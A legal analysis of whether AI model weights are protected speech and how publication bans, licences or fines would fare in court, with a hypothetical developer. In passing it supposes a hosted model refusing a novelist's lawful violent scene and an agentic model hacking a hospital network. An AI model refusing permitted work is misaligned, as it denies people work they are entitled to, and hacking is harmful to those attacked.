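Krause disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's musical comparison. Playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. If all code were speech, Krause reasoned, laws against spreading viruses and ransomware would be in doubt. A better comparison was the aeronautical chart, which conveys information but which courts treat as a tool, much like a compass. (The chart comes from the 1991 mushroom encyclopaedia case, in which the judges contrasted it with the book.)

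Defense Distributed's complaint failed for two reasons. First, it listed many kinds of file without identifying which ones the statute prohibited. Some were plain text files about federal gun laws, and New Jersey had not restricted those. Second, it gave the court almost no basis for judging whether the prohibited files were expressive. The company called them important technical, scientific, artistic and political expression, but did not explain what each kind of file conveyed or how people used it. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add these facts.

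The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether printable gun files are speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, nevertheless considers the five-factor test a significant addition to First Amendment law. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* welcomes the ruling as a victory for regulation; Everytown, a gun-safety organisation, had supported New Jersey in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) instead emphasises that technology companies now have a better chance of protecting their code. Both readings are reasonable, because a company in the Third Circuit can win First Amendment coverage but must prove its case with facts about the file.

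The court also rejected a vagueness challenge to the words "may be used" in New Jersey's statute. The statute applied to a narrow class of digital files, and the prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a file could program a printer to make a gun. This should help anyone drafting a ban on publishing "a set of weights sufficient to run the model", since whether the weights are sufficient is also a question of fact.

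### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and its co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, have asked the Supreme Court to take the case (No. 26-184). *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by their lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026), presents two questions. One is whether the case should have returned to Texas, where it began. The other is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or covers such code only when there are additional signs of expression.

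The petition argues that the appeals courts are split because the Sixth Circuit considers a program's function after finding coverage, while the Third Circuit considers it before. Blackman and Flores compare code to threats and incitement, which can be very harmful. Courts treat these as speech and ask when the government may punish them. The lawyers also cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC said that other appeals courts agreed that code can be speech. But the government had conceded the point, so the court didn't have to resolve it.

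Krause openly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning, but the disagreement may not often change the outcome. Junger wrote his code to teach people about computers, so he would probably have passed the Third Circuit's test too, and the Sixth Circuit did not have to decide how to treat design files for a printer. The practical difference is greatest at the start of a lawsuit, when the Third Circuit's rule requires a publisher to explain an unfamiliar technology in detail to avoid dismissal. According to Blackman and Flores, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five-factor test two weeks after the ruling and refused another company temporary relief because its pleadings lacked the necessary facts.

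New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition, but the justices asked for a response on 24 September, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The state filed its opposition on 25 November. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. A request for a response usually means that at least one justice is interested, though possibly only in the dispute over Texas.

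Even if the petitioners won, Firm A would still have to show that weights communicate something, because the petitioners' question concerns *communicative* code.

### The case that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that model weights communicate almost nothing between people. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while weights serve mainly to make a machine act. Rozenshtein compares a short program that builds a toy model with that model's weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the program, but even an expert can't get any meaning from the list of numbers. Firm A's model has 400 billion weights, which would take more than 12,000 years to read at one per second.

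Rozenshtein argues that a file is not speech just because people can learn from it. He relies on an example that the law professor Orin Kerr used against *Junger* in 2000. The inventor of a padlock may best explain how it works by handing one over and letting the other person take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech about itself, and robbing a bank would be speech about how to rob banks. The Third Circuit adopted the bank robbery example.

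Kerr's padlock example is a good reply to the claim that weights are speech because engineers can study them, but it does not fully fit a language model. People can learn only about padlocks from a padlock, while Firm A's model can also explain the French Revolution or the side effects of a drug. That information is in the weights in some form, even if nobody can find it by looking at the numbers. A court that saw the model as an unusual kind of encyclopaedia would not find the example very helpful.

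Rozenshtein later wrote with two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, that no human writes the weights, because a training process produces them automatically. That is nearly always true, though researchers can deliberately change a few. In 2022 one group edited an older language model so that its answers placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such an edit puts a person's message into the weights, but it changes only a tiny part of the file.

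More recent papers mostly reach the same conclusion as Rozenshtein. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) classifies the release of weights as conduct because people do not use weights to communicate. It also notes that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that somebody might steal. This point is weak, since a novelist's unpublished manuscript is speech and is also valuable and easy to steal.

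Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, focus on what models produce, but their argument also affects weights. They argue that speech requires a person who intends to communicate. A black armband is speech when a student wears it to protest a war, but a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor is not. Developers don't choose a model's individual answers, and they often disclaim them. Google, for example, warns users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent Google's views.

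Part of the paper relies on claims about how little AI models understand, which have become less convincing over time. The legal argument does not depend on them, because American courts have only recognised humans, and groups of humans such as companies, as speakers. A harder objection is that developers do intend some things about a model's answers. They train it to discuss abortion or war in a particular tone, and sometimes write down the principles it should follow. Those choices are much closer to expression than the automatic calculation of billions of numbers.

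### Weights as data and editorial work

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), the main published reply to Rozenshtein, begins by distinguishing weights from instructions. Paradis points out that weights are data used by a separate program, which contains the instructions. Courts have let governments restrict some instructions, including those for making drugs or evading tax, so Paradis thinks the distinction should help publishers of weights.

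Firm A may argue that weights are data and not code, but the printable-gun case makes that argument less useful. Defense Distributed also described its files as stores of information that do nothing until a person feeds them to other software and a machine, and the Third Circuit still asked what they expressed. If weights are data, Firm A also loses much of the benefit of *Junger*, which was about source code.

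Its lawyers would turn to *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records of what doctors prescribe and wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman 2020) used *Sorrell* to argue that the First Amendment protects data, six years before Blackman filed the gun-file petition. Krause answered that the Court's statement was not part of the holding, because the justices were willing to assume that the records were a mere commodity. The justices objected to the law because it was designed to suppress one side's marketing.

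This argument is most appealing when applied to scientific data. A government could hardly ban an astronomer from publishing a table of star positions because few people can read it. Rozenshtein accepts that such data may deserve protection, but replies that people mostly use weights to run a model rather than to describe anything. That is true of a chatbot, but a model trained on climate records might be different if its developer published the weights mainly so that other scientists could study what it had learned.

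Paradis makes a different argument for large language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Developers decide which writing to include and how much to emphasize it, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that compiling and curating other people's speech is itself expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms on an enormous scale. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a trained model differently. On this view, converting speech into numbers shouldn't matter either, since a digital photograph is also a list of numbers that nobody can read without software.

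The comparison with a photograph is weaker than it looks. A computer can turn the photograph's file back into the picture the photographer chose. Firm A trained its model on 40 trillion tokens, very roughly 160 terabytes of text, and the weights take up 800 gigabytes, about half a percent of that. The model can repeat some passages word for word, as Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody can use the weights to recover most of the texts Firm A selected.

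*Moody* also helps Firm A less than Paradis hopes. A social media platform selects and orders the posts its users see, but nobody at Firm A has read the answers its users receive or anticipated their questions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a platform is still making its own expressive choice when it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

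The strength of the editorial claim depends on the model. Paradis mentions a Chinese chatbot built to represent Xi Jinping's political philosophy, which plainly expresses a view. Atkinson and colleagues, who take the opposite side, accept that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model towards particular outputs. A small model trained to argue for one political party could therefore be speech even if a general-purpose frontier model is not. A ban with a high compute threshold would not cover most such models. The specialised biology models that worry many safety researchers have the weakest editorial claim, and Paradis excludes models of protein folding from the argument.

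Relying on editorial choice could also cause Firm A problems in other lawsuits. If it tells one judge that the model is its own considered expression, a lawyer for the hospital's patients will quote that to a jury. Firm A could still reply that editorial judgement doesn't imply agreement, since a newspaper exercises it even when printing a letter it disagrees with.

### Users as speakers and listeners

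People also use models to write essays, translate poems and find information. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the use of open models as well as their publication. If that is correct, a ban could infringe users' rights even if the weights themselves are not speech.

Whether model weights count as speech depends partly on whether a model's answers are speech. In a 2025 ruling in the lawsuit over the Character.AI chatbot, a Florida judge became the first to face that question and was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. The parties later settled. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) argues that many outputs are clearly protected. Atkinson and colleagues disagree, and add that if there is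 no speaker, users have no speech right to receive what the model produces.

Their position seems too strict about users. A person who asks a model for a satirical poem, corrects it and posts it online is speaking, even if the model drafted the lines, so banning the model could burden that person's speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither is speech. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just on the ground that its machine code is unreadable, since people have a right to play it.

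Rozenshtein answers that most people use models through a developer's servers and don't need the weights. Publishing a game's file is often the only way to let people play it, whereas Firm A could offer hosted access the same day. Trevino and Nikolich likewise attach listeners' rights to a model's output, not to its weights.

This answer is strong for most users but not all. A journalist with a confidential source may not want to send documents to Firm A's servers, and a hosted model may refuse to write a lawful but violent scene for a novelist. Both could use another open model that the ban does not cover, though perhaps a weaker one. They would still lose something, which probably gives them a better First Amendment claim than Firm A has. The size of that loss will matter more when a court weighs the ban than when it decides whether the First Amendment applies.

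### What researchers can read in a model

Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that nobody could understand a model without running it or using sophisticated computational analysis. Interpretability research, the field that does this analysis, has since made his description look somewhat too pessimistic. In May 2024 Anthropic researchers reported finding millions of patterns inside one of the company's models, including one that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

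The researchers found these patterns by training a second AI system on the model's internal activity as it processed text, so they weren't reading the weights as a programmer reads source code. Others have come closer to reading weights that way with tiny models. In 2023 a group analysed a small network that had learned a simple form of addition, and worked out that it treated numbers as rotations around a circle.

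Being readable is not enough to make something speech. Scientists can read a tree's rings or a virus's genes, but nobody is using either to speak to them. Interpretability researchers often discover things about a model that its developer did not know, and such discoveries are hard to call the developer's message.

Their work helps Firm A more as evidence of how people use weights. The panel majority in *Bernstein* relied on evidence that cryptographers exchanged source code to test each other's ideas. If hundreds of scientists download open models to study them, a court could find that weights have become a means of scientific exchange, at least among those scientists. The evidence for this is better than it was in 2024 and will probably keep improving. But most people who download Firm A's model will want to run it rather than study it, even if interpretability tools improve.

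### Firm A's upload under the Third Circuit's test

Suppose Firm A sues in New Jersey to stop the government from enforcing a publication ban. In one version, the firm wants to upload only the weights. In another, it also wants to publish a research paper, the source code for training and running the model, and detailed documentation.

| What the court considers | Weights alone | Weights with the paper, code and documentation |
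|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers that only software can use | The same numbers, next to text and code that people can read |
| Use in context | Almost everyone runs the model | Almost everyone runs it, but some researchers use it to check the paper |
| Who is communicating with whom | Mostly Firm A with its users' computers | Firm A also communicates with other researchers |
| Purpose | To perform tasks | To perform tasks, and to let others test the firm's findings |
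| What it communicates | Nothing that Firm A can easily identify | The findings, and possibly the evidence behind them |

If Firm A uploaded the weights alone, it would probably fail to show that they count as speech. It could point to its editorial choices in training, but it would have trouble identifying an idea that the file conveys to anyone who opens it.

Publishing the weights with a paper, source code and documentation does little to help Firm A. That other material is almost certainly speech, but the ban applies only to the weights, so Firm A could lawfully publish everything else. The Third Circuit took the same approach to the text files about gun laws, which could not help the plaintiffs because New Jersey hadn't restricted them. Otherwise, a developer could make a dangerous file count as speech by publishing a document with it.

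The paper can still change how a court sees the weights. Suppose it claims that the model has developed an internal map of how proteins interact, and that other scientists can verify this only by examining the weights. For those scientists, the weights are part of a scientific argument. The test depends on the particular use that the law burdens, so Firm A would have a good case that the First Amendment covers that use.

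The government could best respond by exempting private sharing among researchers. Scientists could then still check the paper, and the ban would mostly burden members of the public who want to run the model. The exemption would therefore protect research and also make a court less likely to find that the weights are covered as speech. A ban without it would give Firm A its strongest argument.

To avoid Defense Distributed's mistakes, Firm A should also identify the exact file in its complaint, explain which choices shaped the model, name researchers who want to study it and describe what they expect to learn. If the judge asks for more detail, the firm should provide it. Such a complaint might survive a motion to dismiss even if Firm A eventually lost on the evidence, and the lawsuit could then continue for many months.

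The firm's chances also depend on where it sues. In New York, it could cite *Corley* to argue that machine-readable files are speech between programmers. In California, *Bernstein* is no longer binding, so a judge could follow either side. A court in Ohio would have to follow *Junger* on source code but could decide that weights are different. Vagle is therefore right that the question is unsettled nationally, although the Third Circuit's test weighs fairly clearly against treating a bare upload as speech.

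Firm A has one easier way to get First Amendment coverage, which is to announce that it is publishing the weights to protest the ban. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would then apply. It also applied when David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had a reason to preserve draft cards that was unrelated to his message.

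## The constitutional tests a ban would face

If a court accepts that the First Amendment covers Firm A's weights, the government can still win, but it has to justify the ban with evidence. How much evidence it needs depends mostly on why the law restricts the file and whether officials stop the upload in advance.

### What a file does and what it says

Courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it restricts speech because of its subject or message. They are more lenient with a content-neutral law, which restricts speech for some other reason, such as noise. In Mark and Scher's example, a state that bans images of cannabis in public service announcements is regulating content, while a state that bans all televised public service announcements after 10 p.m. is not.

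The government would call a weights ban content-neutral because it concerns what the file lets people do. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* agrees and points out that courts have repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code, which expresses far more than weights do. *Corley*, the DVD case, is one example. In another, from 2008, a federal judge in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

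This argument is strong for hacking, because a model running as an agent can break into a hospital's network without telling anyone anything. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the danger comes from a person reading and following the model's answer. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an aid organisation wanted to teach groups on the US terrorist list how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The government said its ban on helping those groups regulated conduct, but the Supreme Court disagreed, because whether the organisation could speak to them depended on what it wanted to say.

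Firm A would argue the same about a licence test that examines a model's answers on pathogens. The government could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan* (2022), which held that a rule about signs is not content-based merely because an inspector has to read the sign. Mark and Scher think a court could rule either way and advise legislators to prepare for the harder constitutional test.

### Intermediate and strict scrutiny

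A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the draft-card case, the law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not restrict speech more than that interest requires. Preventing mass-casualty attacks easily qualifies as important, since courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation.

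Proving the danger is harder. In *Turner v. FCC* (1994), a case about making cable companies carry local television stations, the Supreme Court required the government to show that the harm was real and that the law would directly and materially reduce it. The Court wanted more evidence that the stations were in trouble. After getting it, the Court upheld the law in 1997, deferring to Congress's predictions because they rested on a substantial record. Test results and expert testimony that Congress collects before voting on a weights ban could therefore decide a lawsuit years later.

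The government must have seriously considered milder laws, though it does not have to choose the mildest. Massachusetts lost *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) because it had kept people 35 feet from abortion clinics without first trying to prosecute those who blocked the doors.

The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose American distribution. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the prediction that China could use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans, without requiring proof that it had already done so. They also let Congress single out TikTok even though other apps collect similar data. Firm A would answer that it is an American company with no foreign government behind it, and that the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

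A content-based law has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive law would serve it as well. Leaving other sources of the same harm unregulated counts heavily against the law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state had weak evidence that the games caused harm and had not restricted violent cartoons.

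Paradis argues that strict scrutiny should apply to weights but acknowledges that laws sometimes survive it, especially in national security cases. Mark and Scher regard *Holder* as the best model because the Court upheld the law in that case without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They expect biological weapons to fit that reasoning better than loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. However, the law in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with listed groups, whereas Firm A would be publishing to everyone.

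### Stopping publication in advance

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, meaning orders or permit rules that stop speech before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for its attacks on local officials. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

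The government could not meet that standard in the Pentagon Papers case. Justice Potter Stewart would have blocked publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but lawyers often treat the phrase as the test, as Mark and Scher do. The damage from publishing weights fits "irreparable" very well but fits "surely," "direct," and "immediate" badly. An enemy can use a troopship's sailing date at once, but a 2% chance that someone will retrain Firm A's model for an attack next year is neither sure nor immediate.

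The prior restraint doctrine applies to injunctions, licences and emergency orders, but not to punishment after publication. A statute that only makes uploading weights a crime is therefore not a prior restraint, even though it forbids a release that a licensing agency might have allowed.

Congress can require a licence for speech if it builds in the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction because the system could delay a film for too long. Under its ruling:

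- the censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time;
- the censor has to prove that the law can forbid the film;
- the court must decide quickly.

In 1971 the Supreme Court applied this to customs officers who had seized photographs, giving them 14 days to go to court and the trial court 60 days to rule.

A licensing agency would probably fail on both speed and burden of proof if it took 60 days over Firm A's application, extended the deadline by 30 days and then left the firm to sue. The July FRONTIER text has a similar problem. An emergency order could last for weeks before a court reviewed the Secretary's technical judgement, and Firm A would have to start the case. Anthropic's draft bill is the closest proposal to *Freedman* because it requires Commerce to go to court. Adding a five-day freeze should not change that, since *Freedman* allows a brief restraint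 while the court decides.

A content-neutral licence may not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large park events without them. Mark and Scher conclude that such a licence needs no procedural safeguards, which slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court still required clear standards and effective court review. A careful drafter would include the *Freedman* safeguards anyway, since nobody can be sure how a judge will classify the test.

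### Three laws put to the test

Suppose Congress is choosing between a flat ban on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a licence that depends on tested capability, and a fine for harm a published model has caused. Firm A wants to publish its next model, which was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| | Flat ban above 10²⁶ operations | Licence based on biological or hacking tests | Fine after proven harm |
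|---|---|---|---|
| Likely test | Intermediate scrutiny | Intermediate for hacking, possibly strict for biology, plus rules on prior restraint | Intermediate scrutiny, with no prior restraint |
| Evidence of danger | That most models above the line are dangerous to publish | Results for this model after retraining, compared with what people can already get | That this model contributed to this harm and the firm was at fault |
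| Effect of equally capable foreign models | The ban may reduce the danger very little | Serious, unless the agency tests for added danger | The attacker could have used another model |
| Narrower means a judge would ask about | Testing each model; exempting research | Hosted access first; a smaller version; a shorter delay | Requiring proof of recklessness; ordinary negligence claims |
| Likely result | Probably struck down, at least for harmless models | Probably upheld if court review is fast | Probably upheld if it requires fault |

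The flat ban has the advantage of depending on training compute, which has nothing to do with a model's message. But it would stop Firm A from publishing its model's weights even if tests found no dangerous skills, while allowing publication of a smaller distilled model that had them. It would also close off a whole way of publishing, which courts dislike even in content-neutral laws. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on nearly all signs at private homes, after a resident had put up a sign against the Gulf War. Hosted access would only partly answer this objection.

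Foreign models weaken the government's case because *Turner* requires a law to reduce the harm materially. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that even sceptical observers rated it roughly on par with its competition. Suppose Firm A's model would raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack by two percentage points if nothing similar were available, but by only 0.1 points if attackers could already download a foreign model nearly as good. The government would then have to justify the ban by the 0.1-point increase it would prevent. *TikTok* lets Congress address part of a problem, but that part must still be material.

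Congress could try to close the gap by also forbidding American repositories to host foreign models. That would make the law more consistent, but it would burden Americans who want to read or use foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, relying on this right to receive information from any source.

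The licence accounts for foreign models better if the agency measures how much Firm A's model would help attackers beyond what those models already offer. The agency could then refuse a model that gives attackers new help and approve one that does not, and its evidence would support either decision. A test of absolute capability would be much harder to defend, because the agency would sometimes block an American model while an equally dangerous foreign one stayed online.

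The fine avoids most of these difficulties because a real attack has already happened. If weights are speech, however, the government probably has to prove some fault. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require proof that the bookseller knew its contents. The Court reasoned that such a law would lead sellers to stock only books they had read. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects that a case about Minnesota's strict-liability law on fake nude images may soon lead a federal appeals court to settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable.

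Intent to help criminals would be enough to justify a penalty. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it had that intent. Firm A would never concede this, so a fine limited to intentional help would not apply to it.

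### National security and fair procedure

Judges defer to the government on national security because officials have information and expertise that courts lack. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court deferred on facts and predictions but decided for itself what the First Amendment means.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department recently tested that deference. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public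 criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which mainly cited the risk that Anthropic could disable or alter models already in military use. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no such access, and the government stopped relying on the claim. The government's own conduct also undermined its case. Three days before the measures, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply its models. Soon after the measures, a senior official told the company that a deal was very close.

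Firm A could point to similar contradictions. If Commerce called Firm A's model an intolerable danger while the White House's review exempted American open models, a judge might well doubt Commerce's assessment. Firm A could also claim retaliation, which does not require weights to be speech. If officials blocked the release because Firm A's chief executive had criticised the president, the criticism would be the protected speech.

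The same judge ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. Congress can pass a general ban without hearing from the companies it affects, but officials who make a decision about one company usually have to hear from it first. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. Nine days before the Anthropic ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, applied similar principles in a case brought by Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that officials had to give notice, disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company respond at least in writing.

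In a real emergency, courts let the government act before holding a hearing. For example, it can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Firm A's upload is closely similar, because if the firm were warned on Thursday afternoon, it could publish that evening. So the government could probably block the upload first and hear the firm within days. But it would have trouble claiming an emergency if it had known about the release for three months.

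### Whether an agency can act without a clear statute

An agency that blocked Firm A without a new law would have to show that Congress had already given it the power. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push power companies from coal to other sources, and the Court held that the phrase did not clearly give it that power. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

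Mark and Scher are certain that AI licensing is a major question, and conclude that no agency has the authority to restrict open weights generally. They consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 AI order, a poor basis for such a restriction because it exists to secure supplies for national defence. The Act might let the president make cloud companies serve vetted customers first, but it has no provision for stopping publication.

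A ban under the president's emergency economic powers could face a different obstacle. As Harvard Law Review explains, a clause known as the Berman Amendment bars the president from using those powers to control "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on that clause to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that Congress had written specifically for TikTok.

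Export-control law has no such clause, so Commerce's best route is still to rewrite its exclusion for published material. Firm A would argue that a statute about exports does not clearly authorise Commerce to require a licence for publishing at home. The government would reply that exports concern foreign affairs, and would cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh's 2025 statement that the major questions doctrine does not apply there. But in February 2026 the Court held that the emergency-powers statute does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and Kavanaugh dissented, so Commerce cannot count on an exemption from it.

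Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the fastest and least accountable tool the administration had when it acted against Anthropic. Rozenshtein thought Congress would have to set proper standards and a process if officials wanted to switch models on and off. A statute that explicitly covered open-weight releases, set out the test to apply and named the responsible agency would remove most doubts about the government's authority.

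The agency would still have to write rules quickly enough to keep up with the models. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant rule can take 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. A 60-day comment period brings the total to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and respond to comments. Congress can waive these steps. An agency can also skip public comment for good cause, as aviation officials did in 2003 when they changed the rules for revoking pilots' licences on security grounds.

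Congress can do little to keep an AI licensing agency independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies, except those of the Federal Reserve. An official who licenses AI models could lose the job for approving a model from a company the president dislikes, which makes fast court review more important.

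### What each side expects

Mark and Scher expect a licence to survive even if weights are speech, as long as Congress authorises it clearly and includes procedural safeguards. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as only a starting point. By contrast, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Paradis and Barthold would leave it even less by treating models or their outputs as fully protected speech.

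These forecasts are compatible. A licensing requirement could narrowly survive constitutional review if it had a clear statute, a test of added danger and a quick hearing before a judge, but a flat ban or an improvised letter probably could not. Firm A might still win its own case under such a licensing law. A court could uphold the law but order the agency to approve the model if the evidence showed that anyone could already download a foreign one with the same dangerous capabilities.

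## How firms could relocate, and what other countries would allow

A ban that survives in court applies only as far as American law reaches, so Firm A might look for a country where it could lawfully publish the weights. Companies and lobbyists often raise this possibility. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the open letter Nvidia organised in July 2026 warned against restrictions that "drive innovation overseas". Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, predicted that heavy-handed export controls could lead firms to move research abroad in search of lenient rules, but gave no example of a firm doing so.

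### What can move and what stays

Firm A can set up a company in Singapore within days and send it the 800-gigabyte file in under two hours. People and computing power take much longer to move, and some of what the firm needs will stay in the United States.

| | How easily it moves | What the US government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Days to weeks, with a possible tax bill | Act against the firm's American property, staff and business |
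| Weights it has already trained | Hours | Treat them as US-origin items wherever they are |
| Staff | Months, and some will refuse | Prosecute US citizens for what they do abroad, if the statute allows it |
| Future training runs | Months or longer | Restrict the supply of chips |
| Customers and investors | Mostly not at all | Forbid them to deal with the firm, if Congress has authorised it |

Firm A also has less reason to leave than the warnings suggest. A ban would cost it the $150 million it expects from the release, but it could still sell hosted access. If hosted access brings in most of its $2 billion a year, the firm would be foolish to risk that income to publish one model's weights. A start-up that publishes the weights of every model it makes would be more likely to leave.

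### Legal ties that follow the firm

Courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise (*Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, 2010). If a publication ban did not mention conduct abroad, it would probably not cover an American engineer who decided in Paris to upload weights from there.

Congress can extend a law to Americans abroad. Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in Paris in the 1920s, ignored two subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines totalling $60,000, which the government could collect from his property in the United States. The federal law against stealing trade secrets would be a good template for a weights ban. It covers conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an American company, or if any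 act furthering the offence took place in the United States.

That wording would still not cover a foreign subsidiary acting alone, because it is legally a separate, foreign company. US sanctions on Iran deal with the same problem by penalising an American parent for what its foreign subsidiaries do.

Export-control law also restricts "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies, and anyone physically in the country. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required them to get a licence before helping certain advanced chip factories in China. Within days the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. Such restrictions are effective because they apply to people rather than goods, but Congress has authorised them only for a short list of activities, such as those related to weapons of mass destruction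 and foreign military intelligence. Congress would need to add publishing weights to that list before the restrictions could cover it.

Weights that Firm A sends abroad remain US-origin items, so they have their own legal tie to the United States. It is harder for the US government to claim jurisdiction over weights that Firm A trains abroad, though the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have covered some weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

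Reincorporating abroad does little to lower a firm's US taxes. If Firm A's shareholders exchange their shares for at least 80% of a new Singapore parent, US tax law generally treats the parent as American unless the group has substantial business in Singapore. Founders who give up their citizenship face an exit tax, calculated as if they had sold everything they own the day before. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $500 million would owe roughly $119 million at the top federal rate of 23.8%. Founders also remain liable for crimes they committed before giving up citizenship.

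A US government committee can review a foreign takeover of an American company, and the president can block it or order it undone, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi could not simply acquire Firm A and publish its model. The committee would have less power to intervene if the same American shareholders owned the firm throughout, or if foreign investors funded a new company with no American business.

A person who has already left is hard to bring back. Extradition treaties normally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a French judge would probably refuse to extradite Firm A's chief executive for an upload that was legal in France. Even when there is a matching crime, the process can take years. New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, at the United States' request in 2012, but the justice minister did not sign the extradition order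 until 2024. An executive under indictment would meanwhile have to avoid the United States and think carefully before visiting most of its allies.

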